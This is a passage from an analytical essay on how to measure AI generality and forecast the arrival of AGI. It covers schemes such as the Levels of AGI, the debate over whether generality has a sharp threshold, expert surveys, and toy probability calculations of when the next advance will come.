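*E* and *S* describe how much people have to do, while most other scales of generality describe what a finished system can do. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best known of these, Levels of AGI, in 2023. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes its levels. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, "competent" means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" the 90th and "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow version and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces some of the examples. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is a narrow virtuoso, and the protein-folding program AlphaFold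 is narrow and superhuman. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 reached only the lowest general level.

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target performance. Narayanan and Kapoor also count tasks, but they hold effort fixed instead of performance. Because neither scale includes the quantity that the other fixes, the two can rank the same program very differently. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself, is narrow in the Levels scheme. It is a striking advance on the ladder because people can give it a new game with little more than a description of the rules and a lot of computing power.

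Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to classifying agents as either narrow or general, and they propose five levels of generality above zero. They put AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, at the first level, where an agent has one specialty and can't transfer its skill even to closely related tasks. An agent at the second level has mastered a family of similar tasks, such as board games. The third level covers several kinds of task that call for different cognitive abilities, the fourth covers most human cognitive domains, and the fifth covers all of them. These levels capture transfer between unlike tasks, which *S* doesn't, because the low-effort tasks it counts could all be board games. The levels only loosely specify how well an agent must perform, and they don't measure how much work it took to make the agent.

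In March 2026, DeepMind published a more detailed successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, memory, learning and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), and two are composite, problem solving and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system on unpublished tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and plot the percentage of people the system beats, which produces a profile of ten scores. An average, or *S* alone, could obscure the fact that a system reasons superbly but learns hardly anything from experience. The paper was more a plan for measurement than a set of results, because Burnell and colleagues considered the existing tests at the time inadequate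 for several faculties, including learning and attention.

Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its tools. They admit that a model's measured intelligence will then depend on what people have built around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They count the improvement from a scaffold in the system's favour, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat building the scaffold as programmer effort, which counts against the system's rung. A capable model that needs six months of scaffolding for each new job would therefore do well on the DeepMind test but rank low on the ladder.

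### What a top would be

The DeepMind scales and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels all have a top because it is defined by reference to human beings. Climbing the ladder of generality reduces effort but can't eliminate it entirely, because even a perfect assistant has to find out what the user wants. Choosing one of a million equally likely requests takes only about twenty yes-or-no answers, but describing a new tax system takes much more. A sensible definition of the top is therefore the point where, for every task on some list *T* and at a suitable reliability, *E* has fallen to the effort of saying what one wants.

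The answer then depends on *T*, and people who define AGI have chosen very different lists. *AGI*, a briefing from the AI evaluation organization METR, quotes a 1997 definition that covers industrial and military operations wherever a human intelligence would be needed. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable work. The early AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, wanted systems that could learn to solve problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation". His definition doesn't depend on a list of today's tasks, because it concerns how a system handles tasks that come up later.

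If *T* contains every task that any computer could do, the ladder has a mathematical top. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2005. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the best expected result. It needs no built-in knowledge of any subject, so nobody would have to prepare it for a new one. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it exactly. Engineers can only approach this top by giving up some generality or some performance, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify which to give up.

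Narayanan and Kapoor compare the search for a practical top to climbing a mountain with false summits. Researchers set a test that looks like the summit, but when a system passes it, they find more mountain ahead. For decades, many researchers regarded the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as the main goal. By 2025, language models could arguably pass it, but they still could not do much of what people had expected of a machine that passed. The comparison implies that there is a real summit, but in a follow-up essay Narayanan and Kapoor came close to denying it.

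### AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AGI is not a milestone* in May 2025, soon after OpenAI released o3, a model trained to search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning. Some prominent commentators were calling o3 a kind of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think this was crazy, but they found it interesting that informed people could disagree about it. They argued that if AGI is as momentous as its believers think, its arrival should be obvious.

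Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a proper milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. To show why, they imagine a future system with the same design as o3 but far more skill. Asked to play chess, at which language models are mediocre, it would download a chess program and play at a superhuman level. In terms of the ladder, it would find the most efficient lower rung by itself. Such a system might well satisfy several definitions of AGI, but it would be unable to learn a new skill from experience without retraining, and they expect it to fail badly at many real jobs.

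Then they sort the definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- Some refer to effects on the world, as OpenAI's charter does. But whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, so no test of the system alone could settle the matter.
- Some refer to what goes on inside the system, such as whether it truly understands or plans. Researchers have not found a good way to observe this, and AI could transform the economy without it.
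- Most refer to behaviour on tests, and developers can train systems to beat a test without making them useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that people could only recognize AGI in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of it should change nothing for businesses or governments. They also suggest that people's intuitions differ so much because each person has particular kinds of work in mind, and the distance between general ability and useful products varies greatly between kinds of work.

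The argument about definitions is strong as an argument about measurement but weaker as an argument that no threshold exists, since a threshold can exist and still be hard to detect. Defenders of the charter's definition could also answer the medical example by asking what a system would achieve if society allowed it to try. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can build a realistic enough simulation of the world to find out, but this too concerns what people can know.

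The essay also changes the basis for the ladder's first conclusion, that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. In the book, Narayanan and Kapoor say this is because nobody can foresee the remaining steps. But if people couldn't recognize AGI even when it was in front of them, they couldn't date its arrival even if they knew every future step. Forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting something observable, as Toner (2026) recommends. Anyone who expects a sudden change should name the development that would cause it, such as full automation of AI research or AI as adaptable as a human being. Toner notes that people also use "AGI" just to say that AI is still far from its ceiling, and the remark that we are not very high up the ladder uses the term this way.

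For several years, OpenAI's board could have cut off Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had reached AGI. The two companies' original agreement allowed this, according to the newsletter writer natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*. In April 2026 the companies replaced the clause with a fixed date in 2032. With billions of dollars at stake, they chose to rely on a date rather than a declaration of AGI, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view rather well.

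### The receding goalpost

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to doubt that anyone will reach the top. When machines take over a task, its cost falls, and so does its economic value. People move to work that machines can't yet do, including work that doesn't exist today. If AGI means doing all economically valuable tasks, the list *T* changes as AI improves, and the top of the ladder keeps moving higher. Even if machines one day did every task on today's list, people could still have plenty of work.

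Automation has usually gone this way, but the argument depends on which list of jobs one uses. If a forecaster lists the jobs of 2024 and asks when machines will be able to do them all, the goalpost is fixed. Even a list that keeps changing stays out of reach only if the new tasks are ones machines can't do. If a system could learn any new kind of work as quickly and cheaply as a person, every new occupation would be within its reach from the day it was invented. The goalpost recedes as long as people keep some advantage in learning new work, so the fact that it recedes is no reason to think they will keep that advantage. The exception is work that people value because a human does it, like a friend's speech at a wedding. Such work might keep many people employed, but it would be odd to count that against the machine's generality.

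### The case for a sharp threshold

Thane Ruthenis takes the opposite view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The main analogy is to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that Turing's imaginary machine could, given enough memory and time. A simple pocket calculator doesn't have this ability, however many function keys it has. A system that does have it can imitate any other computer. No system gets most of the benefit by being almost Turing-complete.

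Ruthenis thinks that human thought is universal in a similar way. People can form a concept of anything, treat it as a unit and build further concepts on top, so that a mass of traders becomes a market and a series of chess moves becomes a strategy. They can also plan with a new concept immediately. Suppose you lost all memory of tic-tac-toe, read the rules, and had an hour to think before playing a machine that moves at random. You would win easily, because you could work out from the rules alone that the center square is valuable. Ruthenis believes that the language models of 2023 relied instead on templates learned in training. A model could be told that a nonsense word stands for −1 and then use it correctly in a sum, but only because it already had a template with a slot for unfamiliar names. With enough templates, a model could handle almost any request and still be unable to create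 a new template.

If that is right, the rungs so far have made *S* extremely wide without giving any system the ability to widen it unaided. One more rung would give a system that ability, and people might never need to build another rung. Ruthenis expects this to take a real breakthrough in design, but not many of them, which is the sort of "one more thing" that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against. Ruthenis allows for a delay between the change inside a system and its visible effects, since the new ability might at first have little computing power to work with.

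A commenter called cfoster0 drew a different conclusion from the analogy. Turing completeness is a very low threshold, which even a computer with only one kind of instruction can meet. It is also the last threshold of its kind. Beyond it, systems improve gradually, through more memory, better algorithms and the accumulation of useful knowledge. Perhaps intelligence is the same, and AI crossed the threshold decades ago.

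The ladder's history supports this reply. A trained neural network is a long list of numbers with some arithmetic, so a programmer with endless patience could in principle have typed one into an early stored-program computer with enough memory. With an unlimited budget, then, *S* has hardly grown since about 1948. Machine learning and everything after it reduced *E*, making it practical to find programs that were already possible. Computing did have a sharp threshold of generality, but it was near the bottom of the ladder, and most of what people now find impressive came later.

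Ruthenis answered that if no special threshold separated people from other animals, we should sometimes see an octopus succeed by methods no human could understand, and we never do. Ruthenis also argued that if general intelligence were simple enough for old systems to have had it, researchers writing rules by hand would have found it in the last century. cfoster0 attributed the human advantage to language and culture, through which people pooled what they learned over thousands of years, using learning abilities that other animals share. cfoster0 also thought the researchers writing rules by hand had succeeded, and that people stopped calling the results AI once they became compilers, planning programs and proof checkers. Planning methods modeled on AIXI are already universal in principle, but in practice they have brought no great leap in quality. The two did not reach agreement, and Ruthenis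 suspected that they would need mathematical models and experiments to get further.

Other readers took positions in between. One, in the comments under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, accepted that universality is binary but expected the abilities underneath it to grow smoothly, with no jump when a system crosses the line, and thought the language models of the time might already have crossed it. Another suggested a geometric series as a model. The sum *a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … equals *a*/(1 − *r*) when *r* (here a number, not a rung) is between 0 and 1. It is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* when *r* is 0.8 and 10*a* when *r* is 0.9. Steady increases in *r* bring larger and larger gains, then a true break at *r* = 1, where the sum becomes infinite. If AI were like this, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that generality has increased gradually but wrong to infer that it will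 continue to.

Nobody in the discussion found a clean test of the threshold view. One could give a system all of science up to some year and see whether it makes the discoveries of the following years. Ruthenis objected that over a short interval, the system could succeed by combining ideas already in the data. With a long interval, such as 1940 to 2020, almost every human would fail too. An intermediate interval might work, but it is hard to say which. The threshold view is therefore hard to refute, which is a reason not to rely on it much. Still, it shows how little we can infer from the ladder about the distance to the top. If Ruthenis is right, a system one step from the top could look much like one with a long way to go.

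### Whether generality is one thing

Some researchers think generality is not a single property that systems can have more or less of. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that the pursuit of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals. They cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is very different from OpenAI's public definition. Another trap, which they call generality debt, is relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about what it is for, even though those decisions must still be made and become harder later.

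Narayanan and Kapoor list eight things that researchers have meant by generality. Among them are the variety of tasks a system performs, whether it can learn any task or only performs many fixed ones, how well it does on data unlike its training data, and whether it accepts problems stated in a general language. A system can be general in one of these senses and not in another. A test suite may cover hundreds of tasks but include few that users care about. A system sold as good for everything is hard to test, because nobody has specified its normal operating conditions.

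Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that a better definition might avoid some of the traps, and they credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about risks. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) is more suspicious of the Levels and lists them among accounts that only purport to be neutral. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think better definitions would be enough. They want AI researchers to pursue many specific goals, and they doubt that a term as hyped as AGI can help anyone choose among them.

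Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this paper to their readers, and it raises an awkward question about the ladder, because the thing that is general changes between the lower and higher rungs. In machine learning and deep learning, the training method is general. The same method can produce a program that recognizes dogs or one that reads handwriting, but each program does only one job. Pretrained and instruction-tuned models can each do many jobs. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, most dog-recognition programs would rank near the bottom, however versatile the method used to train them.

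Measuring by effort partly gets around this. *E* falls whether people save work by reusing a method or by reusing a model, so the ladder can put both on one scale without settling what generality is. It still needs a list of tasks and a standard of success, and choosing those means deciding whose work matters. Language models will rank very high if the list is made up of office jobs, but a good deal lower if it gives equal weight to nursing, plumbing and looking after small children.

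## Can the history of the rungs tell us when AGI will come?

Narayanan and Kapoor give their reasons for thinking that nobody can date AGI, and that it isn't close, in pieces. Some are in their book and some in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Put in order, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. In 1956, when programmable machines were new, the organizers of the Dartmouth conference thought ten people could make significant progress toward AGI in two months.
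2. Researchers have repeatedly reached what they took for the summit and found more mountain behind it.
3. What looks like one remaining step may turn out to be several.
4. Nobody knows which current idea will lead to the next rung, or how many rungs remain.
5. So nobody can say when AGI will come.
6. And AGI is not close.

The conclusion about dates follows fairly easily from the claims above it, but the conclusion about distance needs another premise, and it is not obvious what that could be.

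### Dartmouth and the forecasts that followed

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from the grant proposal for the Dartmouth meeting, which John McCarthy wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, as Bender recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the pioneers thought the problem had two parts, now called hardware and software. They had just acquired the hardware, so software seemed to be the only step left. It turned out to involve several steps, including machine learning, deep learning, pretraining and instruction tuning, with presumably more to come.

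The proposal's prediction was more modest than its reputation suggests, though. Its four authors hoped that a well-chosen group working for a summer could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. That was too optimistic, but they didn't promise to achieve AGI that summer.

Researchers began giving firm dates soon afterwards. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, includes a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took 39. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967 Minsky thought the problem of creating AI would be mostly solved within a generation. Simon and Minsky were leading researchers in the field, and they were wrong by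 decades. The catalogue can't be used to work out how often such forecasts fail, because it contains only the ones its compilers consider wrong or still open.

Skeptics have made mistakes too. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Olivia Helens's 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, tells the story of the chess master David Levy. In 1968 Levy bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0, and said he would stake his life on it. Kasparov won that match 4–2 but lost the rematch a year later.

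### False summits and hidden steps

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their mountaineering analogy to benchmarks, the tests used to measure AI, and not to the rungs themselves, which limits what anyone can infer from it. When a system passes a test and still disappoints people, they learn that the test was a poor stand-in for what they wanted, even though the system has improved. A hiker who has been fooled by five false summits would be wise to stop trusting her eyes, but she has no reason to conclude that the peak is far off, because the next summit she sees could be the real one.

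The claim about hidden steps has better support. One popular candidate for the last missing piece is sample-efficient learning, or picking up a skill from little experience. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions of hours and are still working up to snow and highways. Its author suspects that "sample efficiency" is a crude label for a tangle of different abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor note that language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for some tasks, which fits this description.

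But the opposite has also happened, when several apparent steps on the ladder turned out to be one. Before 2018, researchers generally treated translation, summarization, question answering and judging the tone of a review as separate problems, with separate datasets and often separate methods. Someone listing the steps to a general language system would have included each of them. Pretraining then produced single models that could do all of them, at first with a little fine-tuning and later with none. The history gives no rule for predicting which of the two will happen next time.

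### Four things that might be unpredictable

"Nobody can predict AGI" could mean that nobody can predict the method that will produce it, when it will arrive, the number of rungs left, or its effects. A person can know little about one of these and a lot about another.

The history best supports the claim that we don't know which methods will lead to AGI. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal listed neural networks, the idea behind four decades of later surprises, among its seven topics. The inventors of the transformer tested it mainly on translation. In both cases, people had the right idea but couldn't tell how much would come of it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare their position to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like but futile to try to predict electricity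 or computers.

We may be able to predict when AGI will come without knowing which methods will produce it. For decades, people predicted the number of transistors on a chip fairly well without knowing which manufacturing techniques would make those numbers possible. Scaling laws give AI forecasters some hope of doing the same. But famous researchers who named a year for human-level AI were badly wrong. Their record is a good reason to distrust the next person who names one, and a weaker reason to think no forecasting method could work.

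We can't tell from the six rungs climbed so far how many remain; there could be one or fifty. Nobody has ever reached the top of a ladder like this one, so there is no finished case for comparison.

The rungs are a list of methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't use them to predict AI's effects. They are fairly willing to forecast those effects, based on how slowly earlier technologies spread. They call change over decades their median outcome, though they attach no probabilities to it. So when they say the future of AI is unpredictable, they mostly mean its methods and the arrival of AGI.

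### From unknown to far away

An event can be close even if its timing is unpredictable. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903.

Suppose somebody has no idea how many rungs remain before AGI and gives equal probability to every number from one to twenty. They should think there is a 10% chance that only one or two remain. If they considered every number up to a hundred instead, that chance would be 2%. The answer depends on the upper limit, which we can't learn from the history of computing. Somebody who is truly ignorant of the number has to take seriously both the possibility that AGI is very near and the possibility that it is very far.

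In a 2024 comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander made a similar objection to their essay about extinction risk. Englander accepted that the forecasts were unreliable, but argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that policies to restrict AI are unnecessary.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best defense is to appeal to the burden of proof. People have been announcing that human-level AI is near since the 1950s, and they have been wrong every time. Anyone who says so today should therefore have to explain why this time is different. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* develops an argument of this kind from more recent failures. Its examples include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists, and the many executives and engineers who expected driverless cars to be widespread long ago. (Hinton's forecast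 was that AI would read scans better than radiologists within about five years. The post turns this into a prediction that all radiology jobs would disappear, which is a stronger claim.)

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much a record of failure should lower the odds of AGI. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials and nothing else is known about it, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that it happens in the next trial. If each twenty-year period since Simon's 1965 forecast counts as a trial, three have passed without AGI, so the chance for the next twenty years is one in five. With twelve five-year periods instead, the chance is about 7% for the next five years and 24% for the next twenty. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because a good deal else is known about AI, but they show that sixty years of failure, on its own, still leaves a substantial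 chance of success within a couple of decades.

If AI pioneers announce every decade that AGI is near, regardless of the evidence, their announcements carry no information, and a listener should rely on the other evidence, which could suggest a short or a long timeline. The burden-of-proof argument is therefore a good reason to reject "AGI is near because the experts say so", but it doesn't establish that AGI is far away.

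### A toy calculation

It is tempting to get a date from the rungs themselves. For illustration, give them the dates 1890, 1948, 1957, 2012, 2018 and 2022, from Hollerith's tabulators to InstructGPT, leaving out ENIAC. That makes five steps in 132 years, or one every 26 years on average. Now assume that new rungs arrive at random but at a steady average rate of *r* per year. The chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

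1 − *e*^(−*rt*)

where *e* is about 2.718. With *r* = 5/132 and *t* = 5, this comes to about 17%. But two of the five steps came in the ten years after 2012. With *r* = 2/10, the chance is about 63%.

Other choices are just as easy to defend. LeNet was a working deep network in 1989, so one could date deep learning to that year. Compilers could count as a rung because they removed a great deal of programmer effort, and GPT-3's ability to work from examples in a prompt arguably deserves its own rung too. One could also treat instruction tuning as the last step of pretraining, since it added less than 2% to the computing.

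| Choice of rungs | Steps | Years | Chance of another within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six dates above | 5 | 132 | 17% |
| Also ENIAC, compilers, backpropagation and prompting | 9 | 132 | 29% |
| From LeNet (1989) to 2022 | 2 | 33 | 26% |
| From AlexNet (2012) to 2022 | 2 | 10 | 63% |
| The same, with prompting as a rung | 3 | 10 | 78% |
| The same, with pretraining and instruction tuning as one rung | 1 | 10 | 39% |
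| From AlexNet to 2026, with no rung after 2022 | 2 | 14 | 51% |

All of these describe the same events. They differ in what they count as a rung, when they say it happened, and which years they start and end with. Starting in 2012 is especially suspect, because people choose that year after seeing how much followed it. Recent steps may also look more distinct than old ones because people remember them, and a historian in 2100 might well describe 2012 to 2022 as one step.

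Even someone who settled all this would have too little data to estimate the rate well. Two events in ten years could easily come from a process with a much lower or higher rate. A standard 90% confidence interval for the rate gives a chance of between 16% and 96% that at least one more event occurs within five years.

Reaching a new rung isn't the same as reaching AGI. If one rung remains, the chance of reaching AGI within twenty years is 53% at the slow rate of five rungs in 132 years, and 98% at the fast rate of two in ten. If three remain, the chances are 4% and 76%. If ten remain, the chance is less than 1% even at the fast rate. So the number of remaining rungs, which we can't learn from the history, matters at least as much as the rate.

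### The authors' own objection

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dislike the toy calculation, for reasons they gave in July 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The forecaster can point to similar past cases, or derive the probability from a well-supported theory, as astronomers can partly do for asteroid impacts. The third way is to ask the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment, which is reasonable only if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

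An insurer might estimate a driver's risk of an accident from a reference class, or set of similar past cases, such as the records of other drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which records the insurer picks, which is good enough for insurance. They find no suitable class for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried using extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these helps anyone judge whether superintelligent AI will be built or whether people will lose control of it.

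The arrival of AGI is less unusual than the end of humanity, but most of the objection also applies to the ladder. There are very few rungs, and none of them was the arrival of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor chose the rungs because they worked, so promising ideas that led nowhere, such as Cyc, are missing. Choosing different rungs also changed the answer in the table by more than a factor of four, whereas an insurer can tolerate a difference of 20%.

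Theory doesn't support the estimate either. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as much computation as the human brain, and estimate how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor call these assumptions far more tenuous than those behind asteroid forecasts. So by their own classification, "not very high up" is a personal judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply in two ways. The 2024 essay is about governments that restrict people's freedom on the basis of a number, and they say they have no objection to forecasting as an academic activity. They also accept that people can get "qualitative insights" from past technical breakthroughs. "Nobody foresaw which idea would become the next rung" is such an insight, and the history supports it well. "We're not very high up on the ladder yet" is much harder to defend as a qualitative insight, because even without a number it is an estimate of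 how far away something is, and a reader who believes it will plan accordingly.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, had the same problem when estimating the risk of extinction. The starting estimate for extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranges from one in 10,000 to one in six, depending on how one combines and interprets the reference classes. Freitas Groff still found the exercise useful, because it gave a case for concern that didn't depend on speculation about how AGI would behave. Someone could defend the toy calculation in a similar way, since most of the choices in the table give a chance of another rung within five years that we shouldn't ignore, even though it is too small to count on.

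The summary of *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, emphasizes accountability. When people express their beliefs as probabilities, others can keep track of who is usually right. This works better for AI progress than for extinction. In one of their sharpest arguments against relying on track records, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event, and the other is identical but never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart reliably. But that applies to very rare events. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of a series of AI milestones and another gives 5%, a few dozen results should be plenty.

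### Bigger rivers

Helens objects to arguing from continuity at all. Many people have wrongly predicted sudden breaks with the past. Helens argues that if their mistakes were enough to rule out the next break, no change could ever be bigger than all the changes before it, yet such changes have happened. Helens quotes the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote that a small river seems mighty to someone who has never seen a larger one. An engineer makes the same mistake by building a flood wall just high enough for the worst flood on record, since that flood must have broken an earlier record.

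The objection works against anyone who treats the past as a limit, but it is less clear that Narayanan and Kapoor do so. In their 2025 essay, they say that sudden improvements in AI methods are "certainly possible", but they consider a sudden economic impact implausible. Helens concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035.

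A more moderate argument from continuity still holds. A traveler who expects the next river to be of ordinary size will usually be right, and a person could likewise reasonably expect the next rung to resemble the last few unless there is specific evidence that it won't. This gives a default expectation about the size of the next step, but it doesn't show how many steps remain. Expecting an ordinary step is also not especially reassuring, because the last two together took ten years and changed how hundreds of millions of people use computers.

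Helens also questions the comparison with electricity, arguing that earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI does some of the thinking itself. This is the reference-class problem again. Looking at past technologies can't settle whether AI belongs among them, because the dispute is about which of AI's features matter.

### How the forecasts have fared

Researchers have been asking AI experts about human-level machines for long enough that the surveys now have a history of their own. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of an even chance by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Later surveys used different definitions and different groups of people, so the dates are only roughly comparable:

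- Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance by 2058, and a new group in 2019 gave it by 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).
- Researchers from the 2016 group who answered again in 2019 moved their combined estimate from 2062 to 2076.
- In 2022 the median date for an even chance was 2060, and in 2023 it was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

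The estimates barely moved for years, and one group became more pessimistic just as pretrained models were taking off. Then the estimated date moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. The experts seem to have been reacting to new rungs more than anticipating them, as we would expect from Narayanan and Kapoor's first conclusion.

The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. In 2023 researchers gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and an even chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, and since an occupation is made up of tasks, it is hard to see how both answers could be right. The analysts' choices also matter. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each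 respondent gave just three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts must use their judgment to fit a full curve to each set of answers and then to combine the curves.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* stresses that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has never arrived. The best available evidence is how well people have predicted smaller things. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored a range of forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

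The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which collected forecasts from 339 experts, reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter at about 81% and another quarter at only 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and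 the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasts were also too low on more commercial questions. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, was fairly accurate, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Todd says his own forecasts missed because progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. He often split the difference between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

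Over this period, forecasters predicted AI's effects on the economy as a whole better than they predicted its abilities. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis but counts against their remark about the ladder.

Todd's results have limits. Eighteen months is a short time, and many of the forecasts concerned benchmarks or revenue, which can rise quickly without AGI being close. Several forecasts were his own, some of them informal. He had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the findings are convenient for him, though he reports his own failures in detail. Not all of the company leaders' boldest claims came true. In late 2024, Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says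 Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recounts. At Davos in 2025, Dario Amodei predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and that deadline hasn't passed.

Still, the results weaken the burden-of-proof defense. That defense depends on a pattern of people expecting rapid progress and being wrong, and the pattern has recently reversed on the questions that Todd could check. The results also count against a bias that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasized in 2024. They suspected that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that this inflates the researchers' estimates of AI's risks. The same bias could also raise researchers' forecasts of progress, but their forecasts were still too low.

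To get a clear result, a forecaster has to ask about something definite, such as an exam score, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this makes the question uninteresting. Their 2025 essay cites a Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which was defined by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this definition so watered down that the forecast shows little about AI's effects, and they are probably right. But their own remark about height, "not very high up", is too vague to score against the forecasts that Todd checked, because it gives no date, no probability and no description of what a higher position would look like.

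## Is the history better explained by growing computing power?

Since the first neural networks of the 1950s, the price of a calculation has fallen by a factor of more than a billion, and methods that once looked hopeless have started to work. Many AI researchers think this explains most of the history. They see progress as a fairly smooth result of more *compute*, the amount of arithmetic used to train or run a system, and the rungs as names for points along the curve. If they are right, a forecaster could ask how much compute people will buy instead of how many rungs remain.

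### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. In chess, most researchers tried to encode what good players understand, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly through massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers eventually replaced hand-designed edge detectors with networks that learn.

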